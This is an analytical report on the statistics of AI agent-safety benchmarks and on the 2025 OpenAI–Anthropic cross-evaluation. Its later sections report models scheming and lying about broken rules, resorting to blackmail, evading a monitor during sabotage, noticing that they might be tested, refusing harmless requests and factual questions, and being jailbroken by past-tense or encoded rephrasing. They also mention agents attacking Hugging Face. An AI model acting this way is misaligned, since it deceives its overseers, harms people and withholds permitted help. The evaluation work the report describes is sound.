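| AgentHarm | Refuse harmful tasks that take several steps | 44 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Resist hidden instructions in a simulated workplace chat | 100 | 5 |

Eighteen models had usable results on the first three benchmarks. The correlations of −0.64 and +0.02 are between a model's safety score on AgentHarm and its specificity on R-Judge, the share of harmless records it correctly labels as harmless.

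The benchmarks measure different constructs, so they can disagree without any of them being faulty. Because of this disagreement, a company's choice of benchmark can change its choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models (0.89) and the lowest R-Judge specificity (0.04). That reversal is clear without calculating a correlation, but showing that models good at one task are generally bad at the other would require many more models.

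The choice of metric within a benchmark also matters. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe". A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a program that always answered "safe" would score 1. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with AgentHarm using four R-Judge metrics. Across the 18 models, the correlations ranged from −0.29 to +0.02, so the strong trade-off did not reappear under any of the four.

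### From seven models to eighteen

A correlation of −0.64 among seven models is not unusual even if the two rankings are unrelated. Chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about one time in four. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models and found correlations that large in a quarter of the draws. A rank correlation among seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

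Eighteen models are better, but still few. Wang and colleagues calculate that a panel of this size has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.62 or more. A standard approximation gives the same answer. It transforms a correlation ρ into

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For 80% power at the 5% level, z has to be at least 2.8/√(n − 3). The smallest detectable correlation is then about 0.89 with seven models and 0.62 with 18. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 would take about 47 models.

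The same approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.94 to +0.22 for the original correlation and −0.45 to +0.48 for the later one. The larger panel therefore gives good reason to drop the claim of a strong trade-off, but it doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 18 models as independent. The models came from only eight companies, and models from one company can share training data and methods. Wang and colleagues checked this by leaving out one company at a time:

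| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Correlation | Range when one company is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

Recalculating the first row from the published scores shows that OpenAI and Meta affect the result most. Leaving out OpenAI's six models gives −0.22, and leaving out Meta's three gives +0.39. A reader could therefore report a weak trade-off, no relationship or moderate agreement, depending on which companies the panel included.

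Other correlations in the audit also moved towards zero as the panel grew:

| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and the knowledge test MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, adjusted for knowledge | +0.41 (18 models) | +0.23 (25 models) |
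| Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

Shrinkage of this kind is common in small studies because researchers are more likely to follow up striking early results, some of which are striking only by chance. But the larger panels here contain the smaller ones, so they are not independent repeats. For the last row, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the correlation may not have changed. Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing the previous one and treat all their analyses as exploratory.

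A small panel can still reveal a very strong relationship. Across 19 models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, after adjustment for knowledge. Wang and colleagues resampled the companies and got a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a positive correlation was expected. Two further models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would have been about −0.22 to +0.90.

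Wang and colleagues' audit of 18 models needed more models, preferably from more companies. It also needed repeated runs, because each model took each benchmark only once. More items on each benchmark would have changed the rankings very little, because when the team randomly split the items of each of the three main benchmarks into two halves, the halves gave nearly the same scores, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96.

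### An earlier study with twelve models

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared twelve newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach its targets. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they concluded that the rankings were "essentially unrelated".

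The p-value can't support that conclusion. One model had no AgentHarm result, so the calculation used 11 models. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.3, the test would detect it only about half the time. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so the low value is some evidence against strong agreement, but it doesn't distinguish weak agreement from none.

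The four benchmarks also provided less information than their number suggests, because InjecAgent hardly ranked the models. Ten of the 11 models had no failures in its 50 cases, and the other had one. The value of W depends on how the calculation treats such ties. With the usual correction, the rounded rates in the paper give a W of about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67, not 0.10 and 0.94.

The AgentHarm ranking is uncertain because each model attempted only 50 tasks. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of 4% (95% interval 1% to 13%), and Minimax M2.7 had 12% (6% to 24%). A different set of 50 tasks could easily have reversed their order.

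Some of the disagreements are much too large for chance to explain. Grok 4.20 scored 74% on AgentHarm, far worse than GPT-5.4's 4%. GPT-5.4 was also the judge on that benchmark, which could have helped its score, but probably not by 70 points. On AgentDojo, however, attacks succeeded against Grok in 40% of cases and against GPT-5.4 in all of them. The choice of benchmark clearly changes which of these two models looks safer, and the test of all the rankings together adds little to the evidence for that.

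### The power of Cochran's Q

Cochran's Q, which tests whether several results differ by more than chance, also has low power when there are few sources. Its power can be calculated exactly under simple assumptions. Suppose k sources have the same standard error, SE, and their underlying rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Each reported figure then has variance SE² + τ², where SE² comes from chance error and τ² from real differences between sources.

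Q divides the squared distances from the mean by SE² alone. Real differences therefore make Q larger than it would be under chance, by a factor of (SE² + τ²)/SE². Dividing by that factor restores the usual distribution:

Q / (1 + τ²/SE²) follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, gives the same result in terms of I². If c is the value that Q must exceed to be significant, the power is

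P(χ² with k − 1 degrees of freedom > c / (1 + τ²/SE²)).

At the 5% level, c is 3.84 for two sources, 5.99 for three, 9.49 for five and 15.51 for nine. For three sources the formula simplifies to

power = 0.05^[1 / (1 + τ²/SE²)].

When τ equals the standard error, for example, the exponent is one half and the power is √0.05, or 22%. The table gives the power for other cases. "True I²" is the actual share of variation due to heterogeneity, τ²/(τ² + SE²), not an estimate from the data.

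| τ divided by SE | True I² | 2 sources | 3 sources | 5 sources | 9 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 8% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| 1.73 | 75% | 33% | 47% | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| **τ/SE needed for 80% power** | | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

If three developers have failure rates near 3% and each tests 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each rate is about 0.54 points. For Q to have 80% power, τ would have to be about 1.9 points, which means the highest and lowest underlying rates would typically differ by more than 3 points. Q would often fail to detect smaller differences, including many that a customer would care about.

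Some of this difficulty comes from assuming that the sources are a random sample. Even if developers in general vary widely, three of them can have similar rates by chance, which leaves little difference for Q to detect. If the question concerns only these three developers, their underlying rates are fixed, and 80% power requires a standard deviation between those rates of about 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.5. When the standard deviation equals one standard error, treating the rates as fixed still gives a power of only about 23%.

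The calculation is also optimistic because, as von Hippel notes, power falls further when one study is much larger than the others. This would happen in a comparison of one developer that ran 5,000 prompts with two that ran 200 each.

### Two sources that appear to agree

With only two sources, all the evidence about heterogeneity comes from one number, the difference between their results. Röver and Friede (2023), in *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, examine four signs that readers often take as evidence of agreement. Their formulas give the following probabilities for two sources with equal standard errors (their printed table has higher values where τ is above zero):

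| Apparent sign of agreement | τ = 0 | τ = SE | τ = 2 × SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95% intervals overlap | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| Q is not significant | 95% | 83% | 62% |
| Each interval includes the other estimate | 83% | 67% | 46% |
| The estimate of τ is zero | 68% | 52% | 35% |

All four signs are common even when τ is twice the standard error. The last is also missing about a third of the time when the sources agree perfectly, so its absence is only weak evidence that they disagree.

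In one example, two trials of a drug for chronic lung disease had results so close that the estimate of τ was zero. But the 95% interval for τ extended to 248 millilitres of breath, more than twice the drug's average benefit of 103 millilitres.

### When Q rejects over trivial differences

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can make differences too small to matter statistically significant. Suppose three developers report failure rates of 3.0%, 3.5% and 4.0%. If each used 1,000 prompts, Q is about 1.5 and the p-value is 0.47. If each got the same rate with 10,000 prompts, Q is about 14.9 and the p-value is 0.0006. A customer who had decided in advance to ignore gaps of less than 2 points would still ignore these, even though the second result is highly significant.

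Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, demonstrate the effect with a real set of 70 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after heart attacks. They simulated what would happen if every trial had more patients while the real differences between trials stayed the same:

| Size of each trial | Estimate of τ² | Q | p-value | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
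| Original | 0.018 | 85 | 0.095 | 18.6% |
| 4 times as large | 0.008 | 98 | 0.014 | 29.2% |
| 16 times as large | 0.027 | 454 | below 0.0001 | 84.8% |
| 64 times as large | 0.028 | 1,708 | below 0.0001 | 96.0% |

The estimates of τ² varied because each row was a new simulation, but increasing the trial size does not systematically raise them. Q and I² kept rising because both compare the real differences with chance error, which was shrinking towards zero. An I² of 96% can therefore occur when sources differ by very little. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* says that fixed cut-offs, such as an I² of 50%, lack theoretical justification.

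Rücker and colleagues recommend judging τ against a limit fixed in advance. In their example, a reviewer decides that trials with odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to combine, which corresponds to a τ of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. A regulator comparing failure rates could similarly set a limit of 1 percentage point. This is a better standard than statistical significance, which depends on how many prompts the developers ran, because the limit is based on how large a difference matters. With few sources, though, the estimate of τ is very imprecise.

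### More prompts or more sources

A developer can usually add prompts to a test much more easily than a researcher can add developers to a comparison. More prompts make Q more sensitive. The next table gives the power of Q for three sources with failure rates near 3%, at two values of τ, one that might matter and one that almost certainly wouldn't.

| Prompts per source | Standard error (points) | Power if τ = 1 point | Power if τ = 0.1 points |
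|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.71 | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 51% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 92% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 99% | 51% |

But detecting that sources differ is not the same as measuring how much they differ. The standard deviation of the reported figures estimates the total spread, √(τ² + SE²). More prompts shrink SE until the total spread is almost entirely τ, but they leave the number of figures unchanged, and the precision of a standard deviation depends on that number. For normally distributed figures, the 95% interval for the total spread runs from

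s × √[(k − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s × √[(k − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅],

where s is the standard deviation of the k figures and the subscripts mark the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Sources | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × s | 32 × s |
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 9 | 0.68 × s | 1.9 × s |

If three developers report failure rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, the sample standard deviation (s) is 1 percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 points. The interval would be just as wide if each developer had tested a million prompts and reported the same rates. Failure rates that average 3% are unlikely to have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the assumption that they are normally distributed is unreliable near the upper limit. Setting a more realistic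 limit would require outside knowledge. Lowering the upper limit to 1.5 × s would take about 18 sources, more than the number of companies that publish detailed safety results.

This distinction affects how researchers should spend a limited budget. When the standard error is larger than the difference they want to find, more prompts help a lot. Once it is much smaller than τ, more prompts mostly make trivial differences statistically significant, and the money is better spent on another evaluator or model. The agent-safety audit already had enough items, while the 12-model study needed more items and more models.

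### What a non-significant result means

A genetics paper, *The Association of Aquaporin-1 Gene with Marathon Running Performance Level*, combined two studies and found a Q of 0.29, a p-value of 0.59 and an I² of 0%. It interpreted the I² to mean that all the variability was due to chance and needed no further explanation. The paper acknowledges that Q is weak with few studies but overlooks that I² has the same weakness. With two studies, I² is zero 52% of the time when τ is as large as the standard error.

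I² is little better with three sources. If the true value is 75%, the estimate averages about 52% and is exactly zero in 22% of cases. If there is no heterogeneity, the estimate still averages about 15%. Von Hippel gives an average of 12% for seven sources without heterogeneity.

The power table also shows how little a non-significant Q should change a reader's mind when there are few sources. Suppose a reader comparing three developers thinks τ is equally likely to be zero or equal to the standard error. The probability of a non-significant result is 95% in the first case and 78% in the second, so after seeing one, the reader should still give heterogeneity a probability of 0.78/(0.78 + 0.95), or about 45%. With nine sources and a true I² of 75% as the alternative, that probability would fall from 50% to about 12%, so a non-significant result would be fairly good evidence against heterogeneity.

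For three sources, an upper limit on τ is more informative than the p-value. With equal standard errors and Q above 0.103, the one-sided 95% limit is

τ(upper) = SE × √(Q/0.103 − 1).

When three sources have the same true rate, Cochran's Q averages 2. Even at that value, the 95% upper confidence limit on the standard deviation between sources is 4.3 times the standard error of each result, or about 2.3 percentage points for developers with 3% failure rates on 1,000 prompts. For the three institutes' corrected arithmetic scores, Q was 4.5, which was not significant, and the limit is about 3.6 points. That is more than twice the 1.6-point gap between the highest and lowest scores.

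A non-significant result can rule out differences so large that the test would almost certainly have found them, and it can justify investigating other discrepancies first when time is short. It doesn't justify pooling the figures as if they shared one method, or ranking models without allowing for method effects. Claiming agreement still requires an equivalence test. Q also can't replace checking the methods themselves. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of observational studies, notes that important differences between studies may not appear as statistical heterogeneity.

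### The 10% threshold

Because Q has low power, researchers often call it significant when the p-value is below 10% instead of 5%. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* describes 10% as the typical threshold but calls the test "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies. A *Correction* to a review of low-carbohydrate diets, by contrast, states that the review's use of this threshold "accounted for" the low power.

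The gain is real but small. When τ equals the standard error, the two thresholds compare as follows:

| Sources | Power at 5% | Power at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 24% |
| 3 | 22% | 32% |
| 5 | 31% | 42% |
| 9 | 46% | 57% |

With three sources and a 10% significance threshold, τ still has to be about 3.1 standard errors for 80% power, compared with 3.5 at the 5% threshold. The reader who began with even odds would put the probability of heterogeneity at 43% after a non-significant result, instead of 45%. The false alarm rate when the sources are consistent doubles from 5% to 10%.

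Raising the significance threshold to miss fewer faults, at the risk of more false alarms, is reasonable when Q serves as a screen. A false alarm might take an evaluator a few hours of reading logs, while a missed fault could put a wrong figure into a published comparison. But the higher threshold is a poor reason to treat the sets that pass as consistent. Raising it far enough to fix the low power would make the test useless. With three sources and τ equal to the standard error, 80% power would require a threshold of 64%, and Q would then flag nearly two-thirds of the comparisons in which the sources agreed perfectly.

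## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company also ran its tests on its own models, so both produced results for the same six models. Readers can compare the models under one company's method and check whether the other company's method leads to the same conclusion, which separate system cards rarely allow.

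### How the exercise worked

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. OpenAI (2025) published its own report on the same day, August 27. The six models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The Claude models can run with or without this step.

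Both companies used the programming interfaces that outside developers use, not the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that they wouldn't block the other's tests. In other respects the two set-ups were very different:

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming | Misuse, flattery, needless refusals, blackmail, sabotage |
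| Typical method | Fixed prompts and scenarios | Long conversations with an AI auditor that improvises |
| Judge | Automated grader, with manual review | Claude, with manual review |
| Claude's reasoning | Usually on | Off in the main tests |

Neither company aimed for a precise ranking. OpenAI says differences in access and familiarity make exact comparisons difficult, and Bowman and colleagues focus on "broad impressions" of how the models behave.

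The models are now old. Anthropic's system card for the two Claude models is dated May 2025, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few weeks before the reports came out. Bowman and colleagues also mention that Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic tested after the exercise, improved significantly on misuse. The results are weak evidence about the safety of today's models, but the problems of comparison are the same.

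### Why crossing the tests helps

When every method is applied to every model, statisticians call the design *crossed*. Suppose two developers, A and B, test both of their models and get these failure rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2% | 5% |
| Method B | 6% | 9% |

If each developer published only the result for its own model, readers would see 2% for model A and 9% for model B, a gap of 7 points. The full table splits this gap into two parts:

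model difference = ½ × [(5 − 2) + (9 − 6)] = 3 points

method difference = ½ × [(6 − 2) + (9 − 5)] = 4 points

Model B fails more often than model A, but more than half of the published gap comes from developer B's stricter test. The other two results, 5% and 6%, make it possible to separate the difference between the models from the difference between the tests. Each developer's model serves as a reference for the other, so no outside reference model is needed.

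With 1,000 independent prompts for each of the four rates, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 0.7 points, so the 3-point difference is about four standard errors.

### When a test is harder for one developer's models

In the invented table, model B fails 3 points more often than model A under both methods. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the gap between the models depends on the method. Interactions are likely in safety testing because developers often build tests by looking for prompts that make their own models fail.

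OpenAI tested how models handle conflicting instructions, where a user tries to talk the model out of rules set at the start of the conversation. Human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to every model. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. OpenAI says this is to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models.

Selecting prompts that one model fails can make it look less safe than another model that is equally safe. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model fails, that model will fail on all of them, while the second will fail on 10%. Real models share many weaknesses and don't always give the same response twice, so the actual distortion is smaller.

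The next table adds 2 points to each model's failure rate on its own developer's test:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Method B | 6% | 11% | 5 points |

The average gap is still 3 points, because the two distortions are equal and cancel out. If only developer B's test had the problem, model A's rate under method A would go back to 2%. The gaps would then be 3 and 5 points, and their average of 4 would overstate the true difference by 1 point.

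A reader who sees only the four rates can calculate the total distortion, 5 − 1 = 4 points, but not how much of it comes from each test. If each test is at least as hard for its own developer's model as for the other developer's, the true difference lies between the two gaps, here 1 and 5 points.

Interactions are also harder to detect than model differences. With 1,000 prompts for each rate in the first table, the standard error of an interaction is about 1.4 points, twice that of the model difference. A test at the 5% level would miss an interaction of 2 points about 70% of the time.

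Some tests are easier for their own developer's models. Anthropic ran its main tests in text-only software it had built for Claude, rather than with OpenAI's dedicated tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in tool use in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues are almost certain that this software was the cause. They don't think the errors substantially changed the results on misuse or flattery, but the errors do complicate the results of tests that rely heavily on tools.

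Anthropic's blackmail scenarios probably had the opposite bias, because the company designed them around Claude's known problems. A single correction for Anthropic's method would therefore be wrong for at least one of these tests.

### The judge that made more mistakes on Claude

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. An automated judge scored how harmful each response was. The reported metric, Goodness@0.1, is the average safety score on the most harmful 10% of attempts.

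All four reasoning-capable models resisted most of the attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that the judge's errors caused most of this gap. In its summary, OpenAI describes Claude as on a par with o3 after accounting for these errors.

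The judge tended to make mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Sonnet 4 declined to help with discrimination and then listed lawful criteria, and the judge passed it. Opus 4 gave only lawful criteria and a reminder of the law, and the judge failed it. The judge made such errors on every model but more often on Claude, so the errors did not cancel out between companies.

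Goodness@0.1 can magnify errors of this kind. Suppose a model responds safely to all 1,200 prompts, but the judge gives 36 of the responses, or 3%, the worst possible score. Those 36 can all end up among the 120 worst-scoring responses, which would lower the model's score from 1.00 to 0.70. A simple average over all the prompts would fall only to 0.97.

OpenAI's conclusion is more credible because it removes an apparent advantage of the company's own models. It is still a judgement from manual review, without an error rate for each model. Reading apparent failures can reveal safe responses that the judge marked as harmful, but not harmful responses that it passed. To find those, reviewers would also need to read a sample of the apparent successes.

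Some real differences between the models probably remained. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests rephrased in the past tense, such as a question about which tactics for promoting racism "were" most effective. OpenAI found o3 more resistant to this rephrasing, and most of o3's failures involved encoded text or less common languages. The share of each type of attack in the test therefore affects which company's models appear safer.

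Settings also affected the results. In another test, a model acted as a mathematics tutor who must not reveal the answer, and users tried to argue it out of the rule. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept a "developer message", which holds separate instructions from the company that builds the product. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison because Claude has no equivalent. Leaving it out made the conditions more alike but understated how well OpenAI's models do when customers use them as intended.

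### Refusals and hallucinations

A model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. OpenAI tested this with questions about real people and short factual questions, without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On one set, their refusal rates were lowest for history, at 33%, and highest for music, at 62% for Opus 4 and 81% for Sonnet 4.

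The Claude models had very low hallucination rates on the questions about people, partly because they answered few of them. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also hallucinated more. On the short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

A model's hallucination rate depends on whether its errors are divided by all the questions or only by those it answered. In an invented example, two models are each asked 1,000 questions and get half of their attempted answers wrong. One refuses 70% of the questions and makes 150 errors, while the other refuses 5% and makes 475. The hallucination rate per question is 15% for the first and 47.5% for the second, but the rate per answer is 50% for both. A developer could accurately report either rate, but comparing one developer's per-question rate with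 another's per-answer rate would be meaningless.

Anthropic measured a different kind of refusal, using a judge to identify conversations in which a model turned down a harmless request out of excessive caution. This happened in about 4% of conversations with o3 and less than 1% of those with Sonnet 4. Claude refused far more than o3 in OpenAI's tests, but those tests measured reluctance to guess at facts, so the results don't conflict.

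Anthropic's gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The company's main test used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, all starting from 250 seed prompts. If these totals apply to each model, a gap of 3 points is nearly five standard errors. Even if every conversation from the same seed had the same outcome, which would cut the effective sample to 250, the gap would be about two standard errors.

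### Scheming and sabotage

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, to design 13 scenarios that tempt a model to break a rule and then lie about it. In one, a model must promise not to use a restricted tool before it can access it, and then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the scheming rates. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini had the highest. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

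That is 1,300 runs per model, but the precision of the average depends mostly on the 13 scenarios. If a model schemed in every run of one scenario and never in the others, its average would be 7.7%. The standard error would be 0.7 points if the 1,300 runs were treated as independent, but 7.7 points if the 13 scenarios were treated as a sample of possible scenarios. OpenAI recognised that a few extreme scenarios could dominate the average, so it also counted how many scenarios had rates of zero, below 5% and below 50%.

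Most of these scenarios came from attempts to provoke OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. If that also made the scenarios harder for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's models might do better on a neutral test than other models with the same average. But nobody has measured how far the effect carries over from one model to another. Some of the models' reasoning also mentioned that the scenario might be a test, and models may behave differently when their reasoning includes this possibility.

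In Anthropic's scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the rates are not comparable with those for the other four. They advise readers to treat the results as proof that the behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how misaligned each model is.

In a separate test of sabotage, a model had to complete a harmless task and a hidden harmful one without a monitor noticing. Success on this test indicates a dangerous capability. The Claude models succeeded much more often than the OpenAI models, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

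### Did the two companies' results agree?

The reports overlap most clearly on resistance to misuse:

| Construct | OpenAI's result | Anthropic's result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weakest; o3 and Claude about equal after review | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 especially permissive; o3 and Sonnet 4 similarly cautious | Mostly |
| Refusals | Claude refuses more | o3 refuses more than Sonnet 4 | Different constructs |
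| Deception and related behaviour | o3 schemes less than o4-mini | o3 blackmails more than o4-mini | Opposite order, but different behaviour |

The weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is the best-supported finding of the exercise. Both companies found it, even though it counts against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI used fixed jailbreaks and its own judge, and Anthropic used improvised conversations and a Claude judge, so a fault in one company's method is unlikely to explain both results.

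The evidence on o4-mini is less consistent. OpenAI placed it among the models that strongly resisted jailbreaks, while Bowman and colleagues found it more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse. Yet in their opening summary, they describe both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Claude overall. A model can do worse on misuse and still make a good overall impression, because that impression also takes in flattery and other behaviour.

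Anthropic's own methods gave different results for o3. In the main tests, o3 often looked as good as the Claude 4 models or better, but in a smaller experiment it was no better than they were. That experiment used a second AI auditor, Sonnet 4, which investigated each model 50 times without a list of scenarios and made many short attempts instead of holding long conversations. Because the methods differed in several ways, the results don't show which difference changed o3's position.

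The companies also used different settings for Claude, which limits the overlap between their tests. OpenAI usually tested Claude with reasoning, and Anthropic's main auditor tested it without. OpenAI found that Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, so this choice can change the result. A fully crossed comparison would require both companies to use the same settings for each model.

### The limit set by six models

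Even a perfect crossed design can't show much about two companies in general if they supply only six models. Suppose both Claude models beat all four OpenAI models on some test. An exact rank test asks how often this would happen if the company made no difference and every order were equally likely. Two models can occupy two of six places in

6! / (2! × 4!) = 15

ways, and only one of these puts both Claude models on top. The one-sided p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. No result can produce a smaller one, however large the gap in scores and however many prompts the companies use. More models would lower the limit:

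| Models from each company | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 2 and 5 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/35 = 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 4 and 4 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 0.029 |

A one-sided rank test of whether Claude models are safer than OpenAI's would need at least one more model to reach the 5% level. Even then, it would reach that level only if the two companies' models did not overlap in the ranking, and in the actual results they often did. The test also assumes that the models are independent, which is as doubtful here as in the agent-safety audit.

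The limit doesn't apply to a comparison of two particular models. To compare o3 with Sonnet 4 on scheming, an analyst could count how many of the 13 scenarios each model won. If there were no ties, winning 11 scenarios would give a two-sided p-value of 0.02, and winning 10 would give 0.09. More scenarios would make that comparison more precise, but they wouldn't help answer the question about the companies.

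### Who could supply further evaluators

An outside evaluator has no model of its own, so there is one less reason for its tests to favour or disadvantage one company. Several organisations have already worked with more than one developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

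Bowman and colleagues expect exercises coordinated between developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these exercises take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They suggest that publishing test materials would let more evaluators take part. In May, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on designing outside tests.

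In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), on Boise State Public Radio's site. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

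Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun to give METR such access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). OpenAI signed up four organisations a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By late November the arrangements were as follows:

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access; no approval needed to publish |
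| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring during a large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two reports planned |
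| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's terms let it require narrow redactions but not veto METR's findings, and that METR can object to a redaction in public. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it.

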